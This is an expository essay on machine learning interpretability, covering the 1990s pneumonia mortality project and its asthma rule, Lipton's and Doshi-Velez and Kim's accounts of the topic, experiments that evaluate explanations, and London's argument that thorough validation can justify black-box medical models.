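# Why interpretability matters when a machine learning model already predicts accurately

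## What a test score measures, and a pneumonia model that scored well

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model works or why it made a particular prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a human can understand. Many of the most accurate models are very hard to interpret. Their developers can show that the predictions are good by checking them against cases with known outcomes, yet still be unable to say which facts about a case the model used or how it used them. Whether this matters depends largely on what the check measures.

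Most of these models are trained by supervised learning. A developer gathers examples that each pair inputs, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory results, with a known outcome (the label), such as whether the patient lived. A training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs closely match the labels. The finished model then predicts the outcome of a new case, or its probability, from the inputs. Nothing in this procedure requires the model to capture what causes the outcome, so it can use any pattern in the inputs that correlates with the label.

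A model could match its training examples by memorising them, so developers hold some examples back for testing. They usually split the examples at random, perhaps 70% for training and 30% for testing, and the model's score on the test portion is its held-out accuracy.

Strictly, accuracy is the share of cases classified correctly, which can mislead when one outcome is rare. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, tested sets of if-then rules on 4,352 hospital patients with pneumonia, of whom 451 died. The most accurate rule set classified 89.9% of the patients correctly by labelling nearly everyone low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. The doctors involved wanted a low-risk group in which only about 1% of patients died. A rule set that met their standard had an accuracy of 44.6%, because it put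 so many eventual survivors in the high-risk group.

Researchers often prefer a measure called AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Giving every patient the same label also scores 0.5, so doing this cannot inflate the AUC as it inflated the rule set's accuracy. The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so halving every patient's predicted risk would leave it unchanged.

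Developers typically draw training and test examples from the same distribution, as Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Accuracy and AUC on those test examples therefore describe how a model performs on that distribution. If cases (x, y) come from a distribution P, the held-out accuracy of a model f estimates the probability that f(x) = y for a new case from P. With thousands of test cases the estimate can be very precise, but it applies only to P. New cases will come from a different distribution if the mix of patients or the treatments change, or if people act on the model's predictions and so alter what happens next. A larger test set drawn from P wouldn't guarantee how well the model performs on those cases.

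The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives an example. Suppose the only orange objects in a collection of pictures are basketballs. An image classifier trained on the collection might learn to label every orange object a basketball. Test pictures drawn at random from the same collection would contain no other orange objects either, so this mistake wouldn't lower the classifier's test score, even though it would also label a pumpkin a basketball.

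Somebody might also catch the mistake by looking inside the classifier, if they could understand what they saw. A model is a black box when people can observe its predictions but cannot follow how it reaches them. One possible reason is secrecy. A lender may refuse to publish a ten-line scoring formula that its own staff can easily read, and publishing it would solve the problem. The other reason is complexity, which publication does not fix. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum and transforms it, and a person can see every weight without understanding how the network reaches its predictions. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained a network with only about 600 weights. Even so, they listed its black-box nature as a weakness, because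 it is hard to inspect such a network to see what it has learned, or to add medical knowledge that the data lack.

### The pneumonia study

That network came from the Cost-Effective HealthCare project, which has become the field's standard cautionary tale. In the mid-1990s, the project brought pneumonia specialists together with machine learning researchers from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University to build a model that would help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. One motive was to save money. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) gives the average cost of inpatient care as 18 to 28 times that of outpatient care. Home treatment could also benefit patients, because those with mild cases are usually more comfortable at home and a hospital is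 risky for anyone with a weakened immune system.

The project used two sets of patient records. The larger covered 14,199 inpatients at 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. In the 1997 evaluation, eight kinds of model learned from the records of 9,847 of these patients and were tested on the other 4,352. Their error rates were all within one percentage point of each other. The smaller set covered 2,287 patients, some of whom were never hospitalized. For these patients, the models predicted a "dire outcome", which meant death within 30 days, admission to intensive care for certain emergencies, or a severe complication.

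*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports the best-known numbers in the story. Its first author, Rich Caruana, had worked on the project's neural nets. On one dataset, the neural net had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. (Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.) The figures match those for dire outcomes in the 2005 evaluation, where 79 of the 686 test patients had one. If someone had picked one of those 79 patients and one of the other 607 at random, the net would have ranked the pair correctly about 86% of the time.

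The large gap of 0.09 probably overstates the neural net's advantage. Logistic regression scored 0.83 with both 800 and 1,200 training cases, and fell to 0.77 only with the full 1,601. Cooper and colleagues suspected that the way they had selected its variables caused the drop. On the larger dataset, the net led by only about 0.02.

Another competing method was a rule learner, a program that searches the training data for if-then rules. One of its rules put patients under 23 with a blood oxygen reading above 47.5 at low risk, which is uncontroversial. It later produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia, as Caruana recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017).

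The researchers took the rule to the project's doctors, who regarded asthma as a serious risk factor for pneumonia patients but said the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana's 2017 account adds that people with asthma probably watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. It is also more tentative than the 2015 paper, which presents the intensive-care explanation as fact.

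A random split cannot expose this kind of problem, because the asthma patients in the test set had received the same prompt, aggressive care as those in the training set. A model that gave them a low risk was right about them, which improved its score. But if a hospital used those predictions to decide which patients to send home, asthma patients would lose the treatment that had made their risk low.

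The project's researchers had recognized the danger in general terms. Ambrosino and colleagues warned in 1995 that their data covered only inpatients. Two years later, Cooper and colleagues explained that they therefore had to assume a patient who was very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. The ideal check would have been to assign patients to home or hospital at random, but they ruled that out as unethical. They also had no list of the patients for whom the assumption fails.

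The smaller dataset included outpatients, which reduced this difficulty but did not remove it. At the cut-off that the 2005 evaluation examined most closely, the net's predictions would have kept 394 of the 686 test patients at home, and five of those (1.3%) had a dire outcome. The doctors had treated 280 at home, and five of those (1.8%) had a dire outcome. The net appears to have done about as well as the doctors while admitting far fewer people, but this assumes that the 132 of the 394 who had been treated in hospital would have had the same outcomes at home.

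The project had hoped to run a clinical trial, and the neural nets were strong candidates because they were the most accurate models. The team judged them too risky for real patients and went ahead with logistic regression instead. Logistic regression had also wrongly learned that asthma lowers risk, but asthma had its own weight in the formula, so anyone could see that the weight was negative and change it to zero or a positive number.

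Caruana and colleagues list several ways the team could have repaired the net as well, such as retraining it without the asthma patients or removing asthma from its inputs. They say that asthma alone was not why the team rejected the net. The team worried that it might have learned similar patterns that no rule had revealed. For example, they suggest that pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive aggressive treatment and die less often. A net could have learned that pattern and put pregnant women in the group to treat at home, and no one would have known to fix it.

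The team inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern and never inspected the net to find it, though people sometimes tell the story that way. They reasoned that if the rule learner had found the pattern, a more accurate model trained on the same data must have found it too. The 2015 paper calls this certain, while Caruana in 2017 is "pretty sure". The inference is a good one, but neither account describes even a simple check, such as giving the net the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the predictions. Neither of the project's two published evaluations reports the asthma rule, and none of the 35 rules in the final set of 2005 uses asthma.

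The pattern in the data is better supported, because a readable additive model that Caruana and colleagues later trained on the 14,199 inpatients showed it again. That model also linked heart disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death, presumably for much the same reason. The rule learner had produced no rule about either. Caruana believes the old net had learned these associations too, which would suggest the team was right to be cautious, but no one had examined the net to check.

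### Which inputs, and what association

The asthma rule shows both an input the model relies on and the association it has learned between that input and the outcome. The model uses asthma to predict risk, and having asthma lowers the predicted risk.

You can know which features a model relies on without knowing whether each one raises or lowers its prediction, and in the pneumonia case the difference would have mattered. A doctor who heard only that the model relied on asthma would probably have approved, since asthma is a serious risk factor, but the model treated asthma as lowering the risk. With the basketballs, it would be enough to learn that the classifier relies on colour and ignores shape.

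Even with both answers, someone still has to judge whether the association suits the purpose. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should leave the asthma association in, because it makes the forecast more accurate. The same association is dangerous in a model used to decide whom to admit.

The two questions, about inputs and about associations, are only a convenient way to organize the field's methods. They don't come from Lipton or from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who divide the field differently. Lipton separates transparency (how the model works) from post hoc explanation (what else we can learn from the model). Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish knowing the general patterns in a model from knowing the reasons for a single decision. One can ask both questions in any of these categories.

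The two papers supply the best-known argument that a good test score may not be enough. Lipton reviewed the literature calling for interpretability and found that its motives varied and sometimes conflicted. They shared a concern that supervised learning aims at performance on a test set, while the consequences people care about arise when they use the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the gap incompleteness, meaning that the formal statement of the problem leaves out part of what people want. They distinguish this from uncertainty, such as the error in an estimate from a small dataset, because statisticians can quantify that error, while incompleteness introduces a bias that nobody has quantified. The pneumonia project fits both descriptions, since the doctors needed to know who would be safe at home and the larger dataset could only show who had died in hospital.

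Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations are unnecessary when a system's errors have no serious consequences, or when people have studied the system and validated it so well in real use that they trust its decisions, even if those are imperfect. Their examples include postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, so the exemptions extend well beyond trivial uses.

Under the second exemption, enough validation can make explanation unnecessary, so perhaps the pneumonia team needed better evidence about outcomes more than it needed a model it could read. The 1997 evaluation proposed a trial that would show the model's predictions to some clinicians but not others, then compare how their patients fared. Other people argue instead that a decision this serious calls for a model people can read from the start, so that a doctor can remove the asthma term before any patient depends on it.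 They consider an explanation added afterwards to a black box a poor substitute.

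## The case that interpretability serves goals the test score leaves out

Developers compute accuracy and AUC using only a model's predictions and the true labels. Doctors and lenders also ask how the model works. Lipton infers in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that they must have some goal the score doesn't capture, since they would otherwise have no reason to ask.

One of his examples is hiring. An employer may want an algorithm that finds productive staff, treats applicants ethically and stays within the law. A developer can train a model to predict some measure of productivity, but ethics and legality are hard to express as a number that training can improve. An employer who asks how the model works is presumably worried about whether it is ethical and legal.

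The argument shows only that people want something beyond the test score. Lipton listed four motives for wanting it in the 2016 workshop version and five in the 2017 revision.

### What people want besides accuracy

Researchers often call interpretability a condition for trust without defining trust. Lipton points out that if trust means confidence that a model will predict accurately, then a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability would add nothing. Trust could also be a feeling, since some people are more at ease with a model they understand, even when understanding it serves no purpose. Or it could mean willingness to hand over control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Handing over control does little harm if the model fails only where a person would have failed too, but someone should keep monitoring a model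 that fails on cases people find easy. A developer can check this by comparing the model's mistakes with people's on the same test cases, so even this kind of trust doesn't obviously require inspecting how the model works.

Suppose a police force uses a model's crime forecasts to decide where to send officers, and the forecasts are accurate. People may still doubt that the model accounts for racial bias in its training data, or for its own influence on crime records. Officers record more crime where they patrol, and the new records then seem to confirm the forecast.

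Other researchers want to learn about causes. Supervised learning finds associations, such as those between smoking and lung cancer or between thalidomide and birth defects, but an unobserved factor could always cause both things in a pair. Interpreting a model can suggest a hypothesis, which scientists then have to test by experiment.

Lipton uses "transferability" to mean a model's ability to work in conditions unlike those of its test data. His examples include the pneumonia model and credit scoring. The American company FICO builds credit scores with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can improve one of the inputs, their debt ratio, by asking for a higher credit limit and spending no more. This doesn't make them better able to repay a loan, and if enough borrowers do it, the score will predict less well than it did on old data. Lenders can notice this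 weakness more easily when the formula is readable, but borrowers can also see what to exploit.

When a model is only used to help a person decide, that person needs useful evidence from it. Lipton calls this goal informativeness. A diagnosis model might show a doctor similar past patients, which could help even if it revealed little about how the model works.

In 2017, Lipton added another goal, fair and ethical decision-making. Courts were already using predictions of reoffending to decide whom to release, and neither accuracy nor AUC shows whether such predictions discriminate by race. People who want to contest a decision about themselves also need reasons they can dispute. Lipton found that published work on interpretability offered them little.

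### Transparency and post hoc explanation

The methods varied as much as the motives. Lipton finds three meanings for transparency alone. The strictest is simulatability, which means a person could take a model's inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Most people could do this for a linear model with 20 weights, but nobody could for one with thousands, so a model's size matters as much as its type. A very deep decision tree fails the test, as a neural network does.

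Decomposability requires only that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning. A node in a decision tree, for example, might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warns against taking such meanings at face value, even in a linear model. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity, probably because vulnerable people are more likely both to get the vaccine and to fall ill.

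Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, but they had no such guarantee for deep networks when Lipton wrote.

A post hoc explanation can be a sentence in plain language, a picture of the image regions that most affect a prediction, a list of similar cases, or a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single case. People also explain their decisions after making them, and others find their reasons useful even though nobody can inspect the brain processes involved. Since the explanation comes after training, the developer doesn't have to give up any accuracy to get it.

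Given these distinctions, linear models are not always more interpretable than deep networks, though people commonly believe they are. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent. But they often need heavily processed inputs to match a deep network's performance, and their weights then refer to quantities with no obvious meaning. A deep network can work on raw inputs that people recognise. Lipton concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense, and that anyone who offers a post hoc explanation should state its purpose and show that the explanation achieves it.

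Lipton also warns that a hospital that insists on transparent models to win doctors' confidence may get worse predictions, and so provide worse care. Post hoc explanations avoid that problem but can mislead, especially if developers tune them to satisfy the audience. He compares them to the explanations of university admissions officers who credit an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason is race.

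### Incompleteness and when it calls for an explanation

Like Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complain that researchers claim interpretability without defining it. In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, the first version of their paper, they describe the prevailing standard as "you'll know it when you see it". Lipton doubts that the word has a single meaning, but Doshi-Velez and Kim give it one broad definition and ask how to measure it.

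They argue that interpretability matters when the formal problem is incomplete, meaning that it omits a goal. Engineers can't calculate a margin of error for an omitted goal and reason with it, as they can when sensors locate a missile only roughly.

They describe several situations in which this happens. A scientist wants knowledge but cannot fully state in advance what would count as knowledge. The engineers of a self-driving car want it to be safe but cannot list every circumstance in which it might fail. A lender wants a fair model for approving loans, but its idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode, or the data may contain a bias nobody thought of. In other cases, the model has the wrong objective. For example, a clinical system might choose the treatment that best controls cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking it.

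The remaining situation, a conflict between two well-defined goals such as privacy and accurate prediction, fits the argument less well than the others. A developer who can measure both goals can also measure the trade-off between them in each model. People still have to choose a balance, but an explanation of the model may not help them choose.

The statistician Roger Peng objected within weeks to Doshi-Velez and Kim's exemptions for low-stakes and well-validated systems, because a system can suddenly stop qualifying. In *When do we need interpretability?* (2017), he grants that nobody needs to know how Netflix picks films as long as viewers like them, but argues that once something goes wrong, the engineers need to know what to change. Developers who rely on an exemption are therefore betting that they won't have to diagnose a failure later, though they can sometimes fix a model without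 a diagnosis by retraining it on better data.

### Testing one loan model at three levels

Doshi-Velez and Kim's most influential proposal is a way to test whether an explanation serves its purpose. For example, a bank could use it to test a program that lists the inputs behind each of its black-box model's predictions about whether an applicant will repay a loan.

The easiest tests to run involve no people. A researcher could count the inputs in each list, assuming that short lists are easier to follow, or change the listed inputs and check that the prediction changes. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this functionally grounded evaluation. It relies on a proxy, a measurable property that stands in for the quality of the explanation. They recommend it mainly where experiments with people have already shown that the proxy is a good one. Without such experiments, a researcher who finds that a list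 is short still doesn't know whether anyone understands it.

Human-grounded evaluation uses real people on a simplified task. Volunteers might see an applicant and an explanation, then predict the model's output or say what the applicant would have to change to get a different answer. They might also make the lending decision themselves. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment in which each participant accepted or rejected eight loan requests after eight practice requests. One group saw only the applicant's details, and a second also saw the model's prediction, confidence and accuracy. Each of the other four groups saw all of this plus a different type of explanation: three similar applicants, the contribution of each input, a rule, or three altered versions of the applicant that would change the prediction. Comparing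 these four groups with the second group separates the effect of the explanation from that of the model's advice.

The most demanding level is application-grounded evaluation, in which the people who normally do the job, here the bank's loan officers, do it with the explanation in front of them. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents a toolkit of explanation methods, gives the example of a loan officer who wants to know why the model recommends approval or denial and how similar customers repaid. A test would measure whether officers given this information make better decisions than officers given only the prediction. The bank would also have to deal with a gap like the one in the pneumonia data, because it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

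Whether an explanation leads to better decisions depends on what "better" means. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a lawyer reviewing possible discrimination in lending, who would judge an explanation by whether it exposed unfair refusals. In an experiment reported in Alex Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers for real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. When the explanations revealed that the model penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. The explanations made decisions worse as judged by profit, but someone who wanted fair lending might say that they worked.

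### Whether the cheaper tests predict the real one

The scheme saves effort only if results at one level carry over to the next. Doshi-Velez and Kim treated this as an open problem. They proposed a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and the measured performance in each cell. Researchers could then analyze the table statistically to find which features of tasks and methods matter, such as how much time the user has or how many separate ideas the explanation contains. This also addresses the worry that "interpretability" covers several different things, since the data would show how many. But filling the table would take a lot of work, because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

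Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people photographs of meals with advice from a simulated AI on whether the fat content exceeded a given level. The advice was right 75% of the time and came with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's answer, which is a standard simplified task. In another, 102 people had to judge the fat content themselves.

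In the simplified task, people predicted the AI's answers equally well with both kinds of explanation, getting 64% right, and 62% said they would prefer to work with the AI that showed similar meals. Among people who made the judgement themselves, 63% preferred the lists of ingredients. Yet when the AI was wrong, those who saw similar meals got 63% of the answers right, against 48% for those who saw ingredients. The simplified task had missed this difference in how well the explanations protected people from the AI's errors, and the people making the judgement preferred the less protective one. A designer who followed the preferences from the simplified task would have picked the better explanation, but only by luck.

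Explanations did help overall in the second experiment. People without the AI got 46% right, those with its advice alone got 68%, and those with advice and an explanation got 74%. But the first two groups had fewer than 20 members each, and judging photographs online differs from the work professionals do.

Even a test with professionals can give the wrong answer if its conditions differ from those of the job. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus and colleagues found that explanations made analysts more accurate at reviewing card payments that an online retailer's fraud model was unsure about. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022). They reduced the share of fraudulent payments from half to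 the true rate of 15%, and they let analysts pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work. They also showed some analysts random or irrelevant explanations to test whether the content of an explanation mattered.

The most important change was the measure of success. Accuracy weights every payment equally, but the retailer loses more on an expensive item than on a cheap one, and missing a fraud costs it a different amount from turning away an honest customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used "percent dollar regret", which is 1 − (revenue realised ÷ revenue possible with perfect decisions), adjusted for penalties and lost future business. On this measure, they found no evidence that any of three popular explanation methods improved on the model's score alone. The study had 500 payments in each condition but only a handful of analysts, so it cannot rule out a small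 benefit.

Experiments like these are rare. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in five tested the method with users, and one in three offered only examples that looked convincing. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower figure of 128 papers out of 18,254, or 0.7%. That is almost certainly an undercount. The search looked in titles and abstracts for a word like "user" or "human" just before one like "test", "experiment" or "evaluation", but not "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Nauta and colleagues' figure is the better guide for papers that propose new methods, and even there most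 researchers did not test with users, a step Doshi-Velez and Kim considered essential.

Some researchers skip user studies on principle. Nauta and colleagues cite the argument that people favour simple explanations that match their expectations, and so give low ratings to a method that accurately reports a model's strange behaviour. This is a sound objection to using user studies to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, which researchers need to test separately. A user study can still show that an explanation helps people.

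### Whether interpretability fills the gap

A demand for interpretability may be a sign that the test score leaves out a goal, but interpretability won't necessarily supply what is missing. Neither of the founding papers quite claims that it will. Lipton suggests that developers could close some gaps with richer objectives, such as by penalising one kind of error more than another, as the pneumonia researchers did in 1995. He adds that a system that learns by acting can discover the effects of its actions, though it still needs a numerical goal, so it wouldn't settle what is fair. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations one way among others to make the effects of a gap visible. They observe that research on privacy and fairness flourished without needing interpretability once people had formally defined those goals. The philosopher Maya Krishnan later built a general objection on this point.

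In the fraud experiment, for example, accuracy didn't account for money, so the researchers wrote a measure that did, without needing to understand the model. A bank worried about discrimination can likewise compare its approval and default rates for men and women.

But people can only measure a goal they have thought of. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. Nobody set out to build gender bias into them, and researchers noticed it only afterwards. Similarly, the pneumonia team learned of the asthma problem by reading a rule it had not known to look for. The strongest case for interpretability is as a way to find problems that nobody has yet turned into a test. Whether the available methods can do this reliably is an empirical question.

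Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, is openly impatient with the field. The title comes from a stock argument for interpretable models, and he complains that hardly anyone had asked doctors what they would accept. Some demands are beyond any method. If people want a lending system to understand what a loan is, explaining a model trained by supervised learning won't satisfy them, because the model has no such understanding. Other problems have little to do with opacity. For example, linear models can't distinguish essential correlations from accidental ones either. Lipton is just as critical of those who say that people can't explain their own decisions, since everyone at the symposium where he presented the paper could explain why they had come.

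In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues show with simple algebra how a readable model can mislead. Suppose a model predicts an outcome y from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is unrelated to y and x₁ = y − x₂. Then y = x₁ + x₂, so the best linear model gives both inputs a weight of 1 and predicts perfectly, even though x₂ alone carries no information about y. The model uses x₂ only to remove a distortion from x₁, and statisticians call such an input a suppressor.

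For a medical example, suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model would use age to adjust the reading. A doctor who saw the weight on age might wrongly conclude that age predicts the disease. Similarly, a weight on sex in a hiring or lending model could mean that the model discriminates, or that it is correcting another input that differs between men and women. Haufe and colleagues list many popular explanation methods that give importance to suppressors, and readable models have the same problem.

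The explanation in these cases describes the model accurately. If x₁ stays fixed and x₂ changes, the prediction changes. The error comes from drawing conclusions about the world from the model without knowing how the data came about. The pneumonia doctors had that knowledge, and without it the asthma rule would have looked like a medical discovery. Interpretability can therefore supply at most part of what goals such as fairness and causal understanding require.

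Nearly a decade after the two founding papers, Orgad, Barez and colleagues write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that the field still mainly lacks evaluation criteria, not methods. They agree with Doshi-Velez and Kim that without such criteria researchers may favour methods that are merely appealing, and they want to judge each piece of work by the decisions it makes possible. They also want interpretability methods compared with ordinary alternatives such as retraining, since researchers have tended to compare them only with one another. They acknowledge that many lines of research lack evidence of any advantage over simpler techniques.

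In one of the successes cited, researchers traced a robot's behaviour back to individual training demonstrations, removed the harmful ones and achieved record results with a third of the data. The benefit was better performance, which a test score already measured, so the example offers little support for the claim that interpretability serves goals the score leaves out.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could distinguish a model that reasons soundly from one that uses a fragile trick, even when the two behave identically on a test. To do this, its findings would have to be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new failures, and they say that many current findings fall short of this standard. In one of their own examples, researchers discovered a shortcut without looking inside the models. The models were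 supposed to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but on popular datasets they could often give the right answer when researchers hid one of the two sentences.

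## The case that thorough validation is enough

Behavioural tests were enough to expose the shortcut in the sentence-comparison datasets, and several philosophers and health-policy scholars think developers should generally validate models this way. They argue that enough testing can justify relying on a black box, and that requiring interpretability in every case does harm when it leads people to choose worse models. They write mostly about medicine, where errors can kill but doctors have long used treatments that nobody fully understood.

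### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of the case in 2019. He starts from the common expectation that experts can explain their recommendations by citing causes. A structural engineer, for example, knows which properties of the site and materials matter, can calculate how a bridge will behave under load, and can tell its users why she chose one design over another. A neural network trained on patient records provides no comparable causal explanation, since it only picks up regularities in the data.

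London replies that doctors often can't offer an explanation either. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors' own judgement can be just as opaque. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in a clinical trial, the doctor has to guess how much that matters, and may not be able to say what the guess is based on or whether an equally qualified colleague would agree.

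Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Trials showed they were wrong. Another mistaken theory led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow transplants. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many had expected to help. They developed cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group, and the trial stopped early.

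London concludes that where causal knowledge is patchy, evidence that something works should count for more than an explanation of why it works. If a hospital network screens 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom have a cancer, a model that detects 90% of cancers will find 30 more than an interpretable one that detects 87%. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless they bring some benefit that makes up for their lower accuracy.

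The comparison with drugs is weak because a randomised trial of aspirin tests what aspirin does to patients, while a model that scores well on old records has passed no such test. London's programme takes this into account. Regulators would approve a model only for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions, and would discourage other uses. Developers would test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of real hospitals and look for the conditions under which it fails. Before doctors adopted it, a prospective trial would follow new patients and compare the model with standard care on outcomes that matter to them. Hospitals would then keep auditing it as conditions changed.

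This position is much more than a preference for accuracy, though critics often treat it as one. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reads London as saying that only accuracy matters, and objects that an accurate system doesn't guarantee good final decisions. Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard made a similar objection in 2024, arguing that putting accuracy first can also be a lethal prejudice. Doctors may reject an accurate model because they can't follow it, especially after seeing it make a mistake. They may also misread the probabilities it gives them. Some pathologists only want a tool to point out suspicious regions for them to judge, so they care less about its accuracy than about why it picked a region. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore leave patients better off.

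That may well be true of some systems, but the trials London wants would reveal it, because they measure what happens to patients when doctors use the model. If the readable model produced better outcomes, it would be the better choice by his own standard. The objection is stronger against people who cite London to justify adopting whichever model has the highest test score.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard also concede that the comparison with drugs is a powerful argument against banning opaque systems altogether. They cite a citizens' jury study in which participants were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other fields. According to *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026), Boge and Mosig reject London's priorities more directly, arguing that he underestimates how much explainability matters, both for knowledge and morally.

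### The asthma pattern as a correct forecast

London doesn't think the pneumonia example supports interpretability. He treats the low predicted risk of death for asthma patients as correct given the care they usually received. The prediction is wrong only if it is read as their risk without that care.

The difference is easy to see in symbols. Let x stand for a patient's recorded features and t for the treatment. A model trained on hospital records without treatment data learns

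P(death | x) = Σₜ P(t | x) × P(death | x, t),

which is the risk under each treatment, weighted by how often doctors gave that treatment to such patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of asthma patients went to intensive care, where 4% died, and that 30% of the others died. The model would learn a risk of about 5%, less than half the average in the larger pneumonia dataset. A doctor deciding whether to send an asthma patient home would need the 30%.

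London points out that this affects every patient, since the records always leave out some of the care that shaped the outcome. He thinks the forecast could still be useful, because it identifies patients who do badly under standard care and might benefit from more. In his view, people should work out which decisions a dataset can support and validate the model for exactly those decisions. He adds that with fuller treatment records, even a simple system would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. This holds only if enough asthma patients went without it, because otherwise the records would contain too few cases to learn from.

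He also worries that readable models encourage the mistake that the asthma story illustrates. One model of hospital readmissions gave weight to a negative cocaine test. A doctor can see that weight and still not know what the test result indicates or how to prevent readmissions. Haufe and colleagues' suppressor variables raise the same problem.

An obvious reply to London is that someone had to see the asthma pattern before anyone could notice that the model was predicting the wrong thing. The history only partly supports this, because the project's published warnings about relying on inpatient data did not mention the asthma rule. People can spot a mismatch between data and decision by thinking about where the data came from. But those warnings were general, while the rule identified a particular group of patients for whom the assumption failed, which gave the doctors something they could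 act on.

London's programme would also have kept the neural net away from patients, since nobody had validated it for deciding whom to send home. But validating it would have required a trial in which patients with asthma might be sent home, whereas reading the rule put no one at risk. The story therefore gives a reason to look inside a model before testing it on people, though it doesn't prove that validation is inadequate.

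### What counts as reliable

London argues from medical practice. Others defend the same conclusion using reliabilism, a theory of knowledge which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this view, people with good eyesight are justified in believing what they see even if they know nothing about optics.

Durán and Jongsma, in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), apply this view to medical AI under the name "computational reliabilism". They imagine a black box called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in trusting a dose if dose-AI is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time, and they don't need to know how it calculated the dose.

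The theory then needs a way to establish that a system is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take four indicators from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data. They can test whether a result reflects the core of the model or depends on some arbitrary simplification. The system's past successes and failures also count, as does the judgement of experts, which Durán and Jongsma consider especially important in medicine. All four indicators depend to some degree on where the system is used. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at the New York cancer centre Memorial Sloan Kettering and at a hospital in Copenhagen.

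Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sorts the indicators into technical performance, sound scientific practice, and scrutiny by a wider community. He uses a notorious 2016 study to show that the first is not enough. The computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals, and reported an AUC of 0.954. (Durán reads this as about 95% of faces classified correctly, which isn't what an AUC measures, but the score is very high either way.) To check that the network hadn't just memorised the photographs, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because nobody has good grounds for inferring criminality from a face.

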